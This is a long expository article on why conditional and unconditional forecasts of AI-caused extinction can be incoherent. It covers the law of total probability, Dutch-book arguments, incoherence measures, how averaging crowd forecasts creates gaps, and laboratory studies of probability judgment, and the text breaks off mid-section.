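# Incoherence between conditional and unconditional AI forecasts

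## What it means for conditional and unconditional forecasts to agree

An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome without assuming anything else, such as a 4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the same outcome if some earlier event happens, or if it does not. Researchers ask for conditional forecasts partly because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to use it, but people can see within the next decade or so whether the earlier event has happened. Simple arithmetic relates the two kinds of forecast, and a forecaster who answers each question separately can easily give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

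Take an invented forecaster. The outcome, U, is human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The condition, C, is that some AI developer loses control of one of its systems for at least a month before 2040. The forecaster gives four numbers:

- P(C) = 30%, the probability of the condition
- P(U|C) = 20%, the probability of extinction if the condition happens
- P(U|not-C) = 5%, the probability of extinction if it does not
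- P(U) = 4%, the probability of extinction with nothing assumed

The first three numbers determine what the fourth should be. In 100 equally likely futures, the condition happens in 30, and 20% of those, or six, end in extinction. Of the other 70, 5%, or 3.5, end in extinction. The implied probability of extinction is therefore 9.5%. The coherence gap is the implied probability minus the stated one, which here is 9.5% minus 4%, or 5.5 percentage points. Forecasts are coherent if they could all come from a single probability distribution, and these four could not because the gap isn't zero.

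No value of P(C) can make these forecasts coherent, because the forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 5% or more whether or not C occurs, but at 4% overall.

### The equality and the bounds

The rule behind the sum is the law of total probability. A conditional probability is, by definition, the chance that both events happen divided by the chance of the condition:

P(U|C) = P(U and C) / P(C)

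Multiplying both sides by P(C) gives P(U and C) = P(C)P(U|C). The same step for not-C gives P(U and not-C) = P(not-C)P(U|not-C). Extinction comes either with the condition or without it, never both, so the two pieces add up to the whole:

P(U) = P(C)P(U|C) + P(not-C)P(U|not-C)

The derivation requires P(C) to be strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise it would divide by zero. The right-hand side is a weighted average, so P(U) must fall between the two conditional forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes this equality, under the name ExpEvidence, among ten logical checks that a forecaster's answers should pass.

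Testing the equality takes all four numbers. If a survey never asks about extinction in the case where the condition fails, P(U|not-C) could be anything from 0 to 1, and the equality loosens into a pair of bounds:

P(C)P(U|C) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(C)P(U|C) + P(not-C)

In the example, the bounds are 6% and 76%. The stated 4% is below the lower bound, so the forecasts would be inconsistent even without the fourth question. The lower bound can also be expressed as a limit on the relative risk, P(U|C) divided by P(U), which is the factor by which the condition would change the forecast. This factor can't exceed 1/P(C). A condition with a 30% chance can therefore multiply the risk by at most 3.3, but the forecaster's numbers imply a factor of five.

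The upper bound is nearly useless for improbable outcomes. A forecaster breaks it only if P(C) × (1 − P(U|C)) is larger than 1 − P(U), so someone who puts extinction at 4% would have to give the condition a probability above 96%. Otherwise, the futures without the condition are probable enough to account for all of the stated extinction risk.

Even the lower bound misses many incoherent forecasts. If the forecaster had said 7% instead of 4%, the answer would satisfy both bounds and fall between the two conditional forecasts, but the equality would still fail by 2.5 points. Without the fourth number, a reader could only calculate what it would have to be, (7% − 6%) / 0.7, or about 1.4%, and wonder whether the forecaster believes that.

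### The betting argument

The traditional argument for keeping forecasts consistent, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats each probability as a price. A forecaster who gives an event a 4% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.04, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the forecaster's own prices on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that prices which break the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book. It also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955: prices that obey the axioms allow none, at least among finite sets of bets.

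*Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) follows de Finetti in defining a conditional forecast as the fair price of a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. Someone who buys the bet on U given C for 0.20 gains 0.80 if both happen, loses 0.20 if C happens without U, and gets the money back if C doesn't happen. A forecaster who gives the condition zero probability can therefore make any forecast conditional on it without risking a sure loss.

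Against the example, a bettor can proceed as follows. Each column shows the bettor's gain in one of the four possible outcomes.

| Bettor's position | C and U | C, no U | U, no C | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a bet on U at 0.04 | +0.96 | −0.04 | +0.96 | −0.04 |
| Sell a bet on U at 0.20, off unless C happens | −0.80 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a bet on U at 0.05, off if C happens | 0 | 0 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
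| Gain so far | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Sell 0.15 of a bet on C at 0.30 | −0.105 | −0.105 | +0.045 | +0.045 |
| Total gain | +0.055 | +0.055 | +0.055 | +0.055 |

Three bets are enough to win in every outcome, because 4% lies below both conditional forecasts. They win 0.16 if the condition happens but only 0.01 if it does not. Adding a bet on whether C happens, sized at the difference between the two conditional forecasts, makes the gain 0.055 in both cases, which equals the coherence gap. For any four forecasts, the same method guarantees a gain equal to the size of the gap, with every bet reversed when the gap is negative.

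The argument is weak as a warning about losing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss is sure only if the parties place and settle the bets. The forecaster can decline, or might meet someone who takes the wrong side and hands over a sure profit. Bets on extinction have the further problem that nobody would be around to collect. The argument works better as a diagnosis, because it shows that the forecaster has put two prices, 0.04 and 0.095, on the same thing.

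### Measuring the size of a violation

A sure gain of 0.055 doesn't by itself measure how incoherent the forecaster is, because doubling every bet doubles the gain without changing the forecasts. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) therefore divides the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, and shows that "size" has several defensible meanings. Its example is a bookmaker who offers 0.6 on an event and 0.6 on its opposite. Dividing by the sum of the stakes gives a rate of incoherence of 0.1, while dividing by the largest single stake gives 0.2. The choice matters more for the extinction forecaster because the book takes more bets. Dividing by the largest stake, 1, gives a rate of 0.055, while dividing by the sum of the stakes, 3.15, gives about 0.017.

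Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divide the profit by the total stake. They prove that, for a list of ordinary unconditional events, the result equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any one forecast. Profits from studies that normalise differently are not comparable, even when both are called arbitrage.

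A 5.5-point difference may not deserve the same weight everywhere on the probability scale. Going from 50% to 55.5% is a modest revision, while going from 4% to 9.5% more than doubles the risk. One remedy is to measure the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) does this when testing language models against the law of total probability, but it subtracts the implied figure from the stated one, so the sign is the reverse of the coherence gap's.

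Paleka and colleagues also object to measures that count only percentage points. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite miss the required total of 100% by 10 points, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%, though the second pair looks much worse. Paleka and colleagues instead measure the profit a trader could guarantee against a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer whose prices move as people trade. A trader who pushed an event's price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens. By their formula, the guaranteed profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second.

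The next table compares these measures on three forecasters, all of whom put P(C) at 30%. The first is the one from the example. The second's three probabilities for U are each 46 percentage points higher than the first's. The third gives extinction a probability of 1% if the condition holds, 0.2% if it doesn't, and 0.1% overall.

| Stated | Implied | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Profit against the market maker |
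|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.5% | 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 55.5% | 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.44% | 0.34 | 1.49 | 0.001 |

In percentage points, the first two gaps are equal and the third is very small. In log-odds, the third is the largest, because near zero the log-odds gap depends mainly on the ratio of the two figures, and here the implied risk is more than four times the stated one. By market-maker profit, the third is again the smallest, because the event is so unlikely that a bet on it guarantees little profit, even though the ratio between the two prices is large. The same issue arises in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024), which measures incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts. With squared differences, only the absolute error counts. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance from information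 theory, the same absolute error counts for more at extreme probabilities.

For extinction forecasts, log-odds or a plain ratio seems more informative, since the disagreements that matter there are about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in two hundred. But log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Potash first raises every answer below 1% to 1% and lowers every answer above 99% to 99%. This does little harm with Potash's test items, whose true answers lie between 10% and 90%. Applied to the third forecaster, it would change both figures to 1% and show no inconsistency.

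### Coherence and accuracy

Coherent forecasts can be very inaccurate, because the law of total probability only constrains how a forecaster's probabilities relate to one another. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%, yet no set of bets would guarantee that forecaster a loss. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 90% overall, and at 90% whether or not the condition holds, has a coherence gap of zero even if 90% is far too high.

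However, a gap does carry some information about error. If there is a true probability of extinction, 4% and 9.5% cannot both be right, and at least one of them must be off by 2.75 points or more. Potash makes the same argument in log-odds. The residual can be no larger than the error of the direct answer plus the error of the implied one, so a large residual guarantees a large error in at least one of them, but it doesn't show where the error lies. The forecaster could restore coherence either by raising P(U) to 9.5% or by keeping it at 4% and cutting the conditional forecasts to 10% and 1.4%, but these revisions represent very different views about extinction.

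De Finetti's second argument for coherence uses scores instead of bets. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition comes true. Any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. In the example, one such alternative is P(C) = 29.6%, P(U|C) = 17.3%, P(U|not-C) = 2.3% and P(U) = 6.7%. Its penalty is about 0.0015 lower than the original's, whether or not the condition happens and whether or not humanity survives. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends the result, for unconditional events, to every continuous scoring rule that rewards honest reporting.

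This guarantee applies only to the total penalty. If extinction does not happen, the rival's penalty on P(U) alone is 0.0045, higher than the original's 0.0016. A reader who cares about only one forecast therefore has no guarantee that coherence will improve it.

### Gaps with innocent causes

Some gaps can arise without any conflict in anyone's beliefs, most simply from rounding. Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities to four decimal places, and calculated that rounding could then produce a profit of at most 0.00005 per unit staked. People answering surveys are rarely so exact. The 30%, 20% and 5% in the example look like they were rounded to the nearest five points. If the forecaster really meant 27.5%, 17.5% and 2.5%, with 4.5% for extinction overall, the gap would shrink to 2.1 points, so rounding could account for well over half of it, but not all.

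Answers also vary from run to run. Paleka and colleagues remark that an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next still has value, and they build a tolerance for such noise into a second measure. This measure tests whether a gap is larger than expected from a coherent forecaster who estimates each probability separately from 400 simulated futures. A score above 0.129 fails. The original example scores 0.19 and fails, while the forecaster at 50% has the same gap in percentage points but scores 0.09 and passes.

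Differences in wording are harder to allow for. Potash put some questions in three phrasings and split the resulting gaps into a part that varied with the phrasing and a part that persisted across all three. Only the persistent part is good evidence of inconsistency, and its size differs between language models. The two parts can't be separated in a survey that uses only one phrasing of each question.

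A change in wording can turn a conditional question into a causal one. A question that begins "If the developer loses control" is about the futures in which that happens, along with everything that tends to accompany it. One that begins "If someone made the developer lose control" is about the effect of an intervention, and the law of total probability does not apply to the answers. In Potash's example of 500 batteries, 59.8% of those charged slowly kept their capacity, but charging every battery slowly would have given 52.6%, because technicians had used slow charging mostly on the newer and better production line. Averaging the interventional figures for slow and fast charging, weighted by how often each was used, gives 50.3%, but 51.0% of the batteries actually kept their capacity. A respondent who reads a conditional question as a causal one can therefore show a gap between conditional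 and unconditional forecasts without reasoning badly.

Averages over a crowd can violate the law of total probability even if every member's forecasts obey it. If one forecaster gives the conditional figures in January and the unconditional one in June, a mismatch may only reflect what they learned in between. The Dutch book works only if all four prices are open at the same time, so a bettor can't exploit a mismatch between numbers from different dates or for slightly different definitions of the condition.

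## How averaging makes a crowd inconsistent when its members are not

Averaging the forecasts of just two people can produce an incoherent result, even if each person is coherent. For example, Anna might think the condition will probably happen but would make little difference to the risk of extinction, while Ben thinks it probably won't happen but would make extinction far more likely.

| | Condition happens | Extinction if it does | Extinction if it does not | Extinction overall |
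|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Ben | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Mean | 50% | 35% | 7.5% | 14.5% |

Anna's first three numbers imply an unconditional forecast of (80% × 10%) + (20% × 5%) = 9%, and Ben's imply (20% × 60%) + (80% × 10%) = 20%. These match the unconditional forecasts they gave, so both have a coherence gap of zero. But the means in the bottom row imply (50% × 35%) + (50% × 7.5%) = 21.25%, which is 6.75 points above the mean unconditional forecast of 14.5% and higher than either person's own estimate.

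The extra risk comes from mixing the two people's views. Calculating with the means gives the same answer as pairing each forecaster's P(C) with each forecaster's conditional forecasts, then averaging over all four pairs. Anna's own forecasts give 9%, and Ben's give 20%. Ben's P(C) with Anna's conditional forecasts gives 6%, and Anna's P(C) with Ben's conditional forecasts gives 50%. The average of the four is 21.25%. The 50% pair contributes 12.5 of the 21.25 points, even though neither forecaster thinks the condition is both likely and disastrous.

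### The covariance formula

For any one forecaster, write c for P(C), b for P(U|not-C), and d for P(U|C) − P(U|not-C), the amount by which the condition would raise the risk. The law of total probability then becomes P(U) = b + c × d. Averaging over the crowd gives

mean P(U) = mean(b) + mean(c × d)

while the probability implied by the averaged parts is

implied P(U) = mean(b) + mean(c) × mean(d)

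The coherence gap is the second minus the first:

gap = mean(c) × mean(d) − mean(c × d) = −Cov(c, d)

The covariance, Cov(c, d), is positive if people with a higher c tend to have a higher d, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. It divides by the number of forecasters, although some software divides by one less. Anna's d is 5 points and Ben's is 50. The product of the means is 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.1375 and the mean of the products is 0.07. The difference is 0.0675, or the 6.75 points found above.

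The gap is therefore zero if everyone agrees on P(C), if everyone agrees on how much the condition matters, or if the two are uncorrelated across the crowd. It can be large even if everyone agrees on P(U). Suppose half a crowd is 99% sure the condition will hold, and thinks extinction is impossible if it does and certain if it doesn't. The other half gives the condition a 1% chance, and thinks extinction is certain if it holds and impossible if it doesn't. Everyone puts extinction at 1%, but the averages of P(C) and of the two conditional probabilities are each 50%, which together imply a 50% chance of extinction.

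There is some reason to expect positive gaps when the outcome is improbable. P(U|C) can't exceed P(U)/P(C), so if two people both put extinction at 5%, the one who gives the condition a 20% chance can put P(U|C) as high as 25%, but the one who gives it an 80% chance can't go above 6.25%. Only people who find the condition unlikely can therefore think it would raise the risk a lot. By the same argument applied to P(U|not-C), only people who find the condition likely can think it would reduce the risk a lot. Both limits tend to make the covariance negative and the gap positive, and the strength of this effect depends on how close people's forecasts come to the limits.

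The gap can also be negative. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, describe a company board that is evenly split over two planned factories, one for anvils and one for balloons. Half the members give the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other half give the reverse. All the members treat the two as independent, so each puts the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at 5/9. If we forecast that outcome conditional on the anvil factory's success or failure, the average forecast is 1/2 in both cases, so the gap is 1/2 − 5/9, or about −5.6 points.

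A stockbroker takes advantage of the board's willingness to bet according to its average forecasts. The board first pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. The anvil factory fails, so this bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The board's average forecast for the balloon factory's success is 1/2, so it also pays $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. It has spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether the balloon factory succeeds or fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a bet that pays if the balloon factory succeeds, with the same result. A member betting on their own forecasts would have refused one of these two follow-up bets, and so would not have faced a certain loss.

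### Weighting conditional forecasts by P(C)

If the crowd's P(C) and P(U) are to remain plain means, its conditional forecasts have to change. The remedy is to weight each person's P(U|C) by that person's P(C), and each P(U|not-C) by their P(not-C):

- P(U|C) = (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 20%
- P(U|not-C) = (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 9%

These imply (50% × 20%) + (50% × 9%) = 14.5%, the mean of Anna's and Ben's unconditional forecasts. Weighting works because the weighted figure is the crowd's mean P(U and C) divided by its mean P(C), which matches the definition of conditional probability.

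Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, report a theorem of Howard Raiffa's about groups whose forecasts are weighted averages of their members' forecasts, both before and after they learn something. If such a group updates by conditioning, each member's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to what the group has learned. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that these new weights are fair, using the example of two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks a horse probably won yesterday and Fang thinks it probably lost. When they read that it won, Daniel has the better track record, and so deserves more weight on today's race.

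Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, makes a similar argument about a disease outbreak. Alice sees a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. If they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and a plain average of their new opinions gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2. Averaging their original opinions and then conditioning on an outbreak gives 1/11. Yang thinks it reasonable to trust Alice less after such a poor prediction, but concedes that this might be unfair if the purpose is to make a decision on behalf of both.

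Members gain weight only by giving the condition a high probability, though. An AI safety specialist who knows little about legislatures might give an AI law a low probability. Their opinion would then count for little on how the law would affect extinction risk, the question they know most about. Giving people more weight on their own subjects does not work in general either. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the pooled probabilities may then fail to add up.

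Weighting can also reverse a judgement that everybody shares, as an example from Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, shows. The two people in it both think that the condition makes the outcome less likely:

| | Condition happens | Outcome if it does | Outcome if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 30% | 33% | 43% |
| Second person | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Plain mean | 55% | 51% | 59% |
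| Weighted by P(C) and P(not-C) | 55% | 59% | 50% |

The weighted figures point the other way because the person who expects the condition is also the more pessimistic one in both cases. If the condition were an AI law, the weighted figures would be suitable for revising the crowd's forecast after the law passed, but they would be a bad guide to whether these people think the law would help. The plain means are better for that, even though they are not coherent with the mean P(U).

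The remedy requires each respondent's P(C) and conditional forecasts; group means aren't enough. A survey could avoid the problem by asking for the probability that both events happen and publishing the mean answer, so that anyone could calculate the weighted figure.

### The median and the geometric mean of odds

Studies often report medians, because a few extreme answers have little effect on them. Others use the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters together, takes the nth root and converts back to a probability. Hess and Levine justify this method by showing that, when several experts estimate the probability of one event, it gives the single answer closest to theirs by one form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ordinary mean has a similar justification, because it is the closest answer when the divergence's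 two arguments are swapped.

In the next example, all three forecasters put P(C) at 50%, so the covariance is zero. The ordinary mean therefore has no gap, but the other two methods do.

| | Extinction if the condition happens | If it does not | Overall | Implied by the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 30% | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Third forecaster | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
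| Mean | 14.7% | 4.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Median | 10% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.2% | 4.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Medians can be inconsistent because the middle answer can come from a different person on each question. Here the second forecaster gave the 10% and the 9%, but the third gave the 4%. The covariance formula and the weights based on P(C) don't apply to medians. Someone with the individual answers can instead calculate each person's implied probability and take the median of those. If the forecasters are coherent, this equals the median of their unconditional forecasts.

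The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason, which is clearer from the general theory of pooling.

### Sums and shared evidence

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the classic work on pooling, most of which concerns two families of rules. A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. A logarithmic, or geometric, pool starts from the most detailed possibilities, which here are the four combinations of C or not-C with U or not-U. It takes a weighted geometric mean of people's probabilities for each combination, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

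Linear and logarithmic pools differ on two requirements. Under the marginalization property, as *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) explains, an event's pooled probability should be the same whether the group pools the probabilities of the detailed possibilities and then adds them up, or each member adds up their own and the group pools the totals. Linear pools satisfy this and logarithmic pools do not. External Bayesianity requires the result to be the same whether everyone updates on shared evidence before pooling or the group updates the pooled forecast afterwards. Logarithmic pools satisfy this, but linear pools generally don't.

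A conditional forecast is what somebody would believe after learning only that the condition had happened. Averaging conditional forecasts therefore means updating first and pooling second, while the law of total probability requires pooling first and updating second. Anna and Ben's gap is a case of linear pools failing the second requirement. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem by Albert Madansky that a linear pool of two people's forecasts gives the same conditional forecast in both orders only if the two people agree on P(C) or on P(U|C), or if one of them has all the weight.

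In the example with three forecasters, a logarithmic pool over the four combinations gives conditional forecasts of 11.2% and 4.0%, the same as the geometric means of odds. But it gives an overall probability of extinction of 7.5%, while pooling the unconditional forecasts directly gives 8.4%. It also puts the condition at 48.9%, although all three people said 50%. Elkin and Pettigrew give a simpler case in which two people both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain gives a 52% chance of no rain, while pooling over rain and no rain gives 50%.

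Around 1980, Kevin McConway, and separately János Aczél and Carl Wagner, proved what Dietrich and List present as the main result on linear pools. If there are at least three possibilities, the pooled probability of each event depends only on what people said about that event, and the pool keeps any opinions that all members share, then the rule must be a linear pool. Surveys usually pool their answers this way, one question at a time. The only linear pools that always respect conditioning are those that simply adopt one person's opinions, which this literature calls dictatorships, so every other rule of this kind produces gaps for some coherent crowds.

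Impossibility results also limit rules that look at several questions together. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can respect conditioning, treat all members alike, treat all possibilities alike and also preserve every probability on which members agree. Yang shows that, with at least four possibilities, any rule that respects conditioning and two natural forms of unanimity is a dictatorship. One form requires the group to prefer whatever everyone prefers, and the other requires the group's valuation of a bet not to fall when everyone's rises. If the rule has to respect conditioning only when all members agree on the probability of the condition, linear pools are the only rules that qualify. This matches the covariance formula, which gives no gap when everyone has the same P(C).

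Whether a pool should respect conditioning is disputed. Dietrich and List accept the requirement for people who interpret the same information differently, but not for people with private evidence. If several experts each reach 90% on separate evidence, the group arguably should go above 90%, which no average can do. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes to Dennis Lindley and to Genest and Zidek the more basic objection that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it doesn't need to behave like one person's. That seems right if the averages only summarise what a group thinks. It is less convincing if someone multiplies a crowd's P(C) by its P(U|C) and treats the result as the crowd's view of how likely both events are to happen together.

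### Different people answering different questions

All of this assumes that the same people answer every question. Suppose that Anna and Ben both forecast the condition, but only Anna gives an unconditional forecast and only Ben gives conditional ones. The stated P(U) is then 9%, and the implied P(U) is (50% × 60%) + (50% × 10%) = 35%. The gap has grown from 6.75 to 26 points, though neither of them has changed their mind.

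*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with three coherent judges who each skip one question. The two who forecast an event q give it 20% and 0%, and the two who forecast both p and q happening give 40% and 0%. The averages are 10% for q and 20% for both p and q, which is impossible because q happens whenever both do.

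If a survey assigns questions at random, differences between the groups answering each question are sampling error and shrink as the groups grow, but if people choose which questions to answer, the differences can persist however many respond. For example, people who forecast what happens after an AI disaster may be the ones who worry most about it.

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* discusses an apparent inconsistency in forecasts on the site Metaculus. The community's median dates for weakly general AI and for a more demanding standard of general AI were about 57 months apart, but its median forecast on a separate question about the length of that interval was about 26 months. Commenters suggested that different people had answered the three questions, or that some had not updated their forecasts. One also noted that the median of a difference needn't equal the difference between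 two medians, even if the same consistent people answer every question. The post's author wasn't sure that the questions defined weakly general AI in the same way, so part of the mismatch may not have been an inconsistency.

### How much of a gap comes from averaging

Real crowds also contain people whose own forecasts are incoherent, and averaging doesn't generally remove their errors. If everyone answers all four questions, the two sources of a gap in the means simply add up:

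crowd's gap = mean of the individual gaps − Cov(c, d)

Averaging can therefore produce a gap even when every forecaster is consistent. Theory and published averages, including those in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies of AI extinction risk, aren't enough to determine how much of an observed gap arose this way. With the individual answers, anyone can calculate how much came from averaging and how much from inconsistent forecasters.

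Standard deviations alone limit how much of the crowd's gap averaging can explain, because a covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. If P(C) has a standard deviation of 20 points across the crowd, and the difference between the conditional forecasts has one of 10 points, averaging can account for at most 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 points. A crowd gap of 5 points would then require individual gaps that average at least 3 points. A crowd gap near zero doesn't show that the members are coherent, because positive and negative individual gaps can cancel out, and the average individual gap can also cancel out the covariance term.

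## Laboratory experiments on how people judge conditional probabilities

If averaging doesn't explain all of a crowd's gap, some individual members must have incoherent forecasts. Psychologists' explanations for this kind of incoherence include random error, reliance on a few imagined cases, and the effect of naming a particular scenario. Their evidence comes mostly from students judging everyday matters such as the weather.

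### Random noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory when they judge probabilities, and that random noise produces the biases in their answers. To judge the chance of rain, a person recalls a sample of days and counts the rainy ones, but misreads each day with a small probability d, so that some dry days count as rainy and some rainy days as dry. If P is the underlying probability, the average answer is

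(1 − 2d)P + d

With d at 10%, the average answer is 18% for an event with an underlying probability of 10%, and 82% for one at 90%. The errors don't cancel out, because when an event is unlikely there are many more chances for a false positive than for a miss.

In Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, the same process covers conditional questions. A person asked how likely rain is on a cold day picks out the days they read as cold, then counts how many of those they also read as rainy. Both readings contain errors, and the average answer becomes

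[(1 − 2d)²P(U and C) + d(1 − 2d)(P(U) + P(C)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(C) + d]

The denominator is the average answer for P(C). If the errors in the two answers are independent, multiplying them therefore leaves only the numerator. The case without the condition works the same way, and the two numerators add up to

(1 − 2d)²P(U) + d(1 − 2d)(2P(U) + 1) + 2d² = (1 − 2d)P(U) + d

This equals the average answer for P(U), so the coherence gap is zero on average, however large the noise. A misread day still goes into either the cold or the not-cold group, so the rainy days in the two groups still add up to the total.

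Joint probabilities behave differently because someone who separately estimates P(U and C) and P(U and not-C) adds d twice, while their estimate of P(U) contains it only once. The sum of the two joint estimates therefore exceeds the estimate of P(U) by d on average.

Costello and Watts tested these predictions on 62 students at University College Dublin, later excluding two who gave the same answer to every question. Each student estimated ten probabilities for each of five pairs of weather events, such as cold and rainy. The law of total probability held closely on average, with mean gaps between −2 and +2 percentage points. But the two joint probabilities added up to 20 to 28 points more than the single event's probability they should equal, and the stated probability of both events exceeded the product of P(C) and P(U|C) by 10 to 14 points.

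The average gaps were small, but individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a student could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The experiment is good evidence against a systematic bias in how people combine conditional forecasts about the weather, but it gives little reason to trust any one person's set of four numbers.

Costello and Watts's *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (2018) also reports results for six pairs of future political and economic events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. The joint probabilities exceeded the whole by even more, 38 and 43 points. Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found excesses of the same kind in four language models. Bayes' rule, which requires P(U|C)P(C) to equal P(C|U)P(U), still held to within 3 points on average in people's answers about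 future events. This is encouraging for conditional forecasts, but it doesn't test the law of total probability, because Bayes' rule doesn't involve the case in which the condition fails.

The results are also evidence against asking a crowd for joint probabilities to avoid the inconsistency that averaging creates, because people seem to overestimate those probabilities when the events are unlikely.

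### A few mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, agree that people judge probabilities by recalling or imagining cases, but explain the pull towards 50% as a sensible correction. Someone who imagines a single throw at a coconut, and imagines it hitting, shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. In their model, a person who imagines N cases and finds the event in S of them answers

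(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β reflects what the person assumes about probabilities before imagining anything. With β at 1, one hit in one throw gives 67% instead of 100%. If the assumption is roughly right, this makes the answers more accurate. It also makes them less coherent, because people apply the same correction to every question, whether it concerns one event or a combination of two.

For unconditional and joint probabilities, the sampler gives the same average answers as the noise model with d equal to β/(N + 2β). The two models differ on conditional questions. In the noise model, people search all their cases for the ones in which the condition holds, while in the sampler they imagine only such cases and then correct the result once.

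The next table applies both models to a forecaster whose underlying beliefs are coherent, with d set at 10%. In the sampler, that value could come from eight imagined cases and a β of 1.

| | Underlying belief | Noise model | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition happens | 30% | 34% | 34% |
| Extinction if it does | 20% | 23.5% | 26% |
| Extinction if it does not | 5% | 14.5% | 14% |
| Extinction overall | 9.5% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
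| Implied by the first three | 9.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Sum of the two joint probabilities | 9.5% | 27.6% | 27.6% |

Both models nearly double the risk of extinction, but only the sampler produces a coherence gap, and that gap is just 0.5 points. Zhu and colleagues' formula for it can be rearranged as

gap = d(1 − 2P(C)) × (1 − 2d)(P(U|C) − P(U|not-C))

The first factor is the amount by which the forecaster overstates P(C), here 4 points. The second is the difference between the two conditional answers, here 12 points. The gap is positive when an unlikely condition raises the risk, because the forecaster then gives the higher-risk branch too much weight, and negative when a likely condition raises it.

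Zhu and colleagues needed closely related events to tell the models apart. They asked 59 students at the University of Warwick about icy and frosty weather, which is uncommon in England, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, which is common. The average gap was positive (about 0.4 standard deviations of the students' individual gaps) with icy weather as the outcome and frosty weather as the condition. It was negative (about 0.6 standard deviations) with normal and typical weather. The sampler predicts both signs, while the noise model predicts an average gap of zero in both cases. Another 84 students judged less closely related pairs, such as cold and rainy, and their average gaps were indistinguishable from zero. The sampler predicts such small gaps for these pairs that the result doesn't favour either model.

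*Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* (Powell, 2023) reanalysed the same data and found that the sampler's account of conditional questions fitted better, but that noise better explained the pull towards 50%. One reason is that the sampler allows only answers between d and 1 − d, and by Powell's estimates of d, 41% of the answers in the first experiment and 60% in the second fell outside that range. Powell also describes the average gaps for the near-synonyms as very slight. The sampler therefore describes a real but weak cause of incoherence, and the evidence for it comes from two unusual pairs of words.

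### Conditional questions answered directly

People may not reach a conditional forecast by dividing P(U and C) by P(C). *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) tested this with 45 Princeton students. The students saw each set of 20 coloured shapes four times, for one second each time, with the positions shuffled to prevent counting. They then answered one question, such as the chance that a random shape is red, that it is a red square, or that it is a square assuming it is red. Each set came up once for each question, apparently without any student noticing the repetition.

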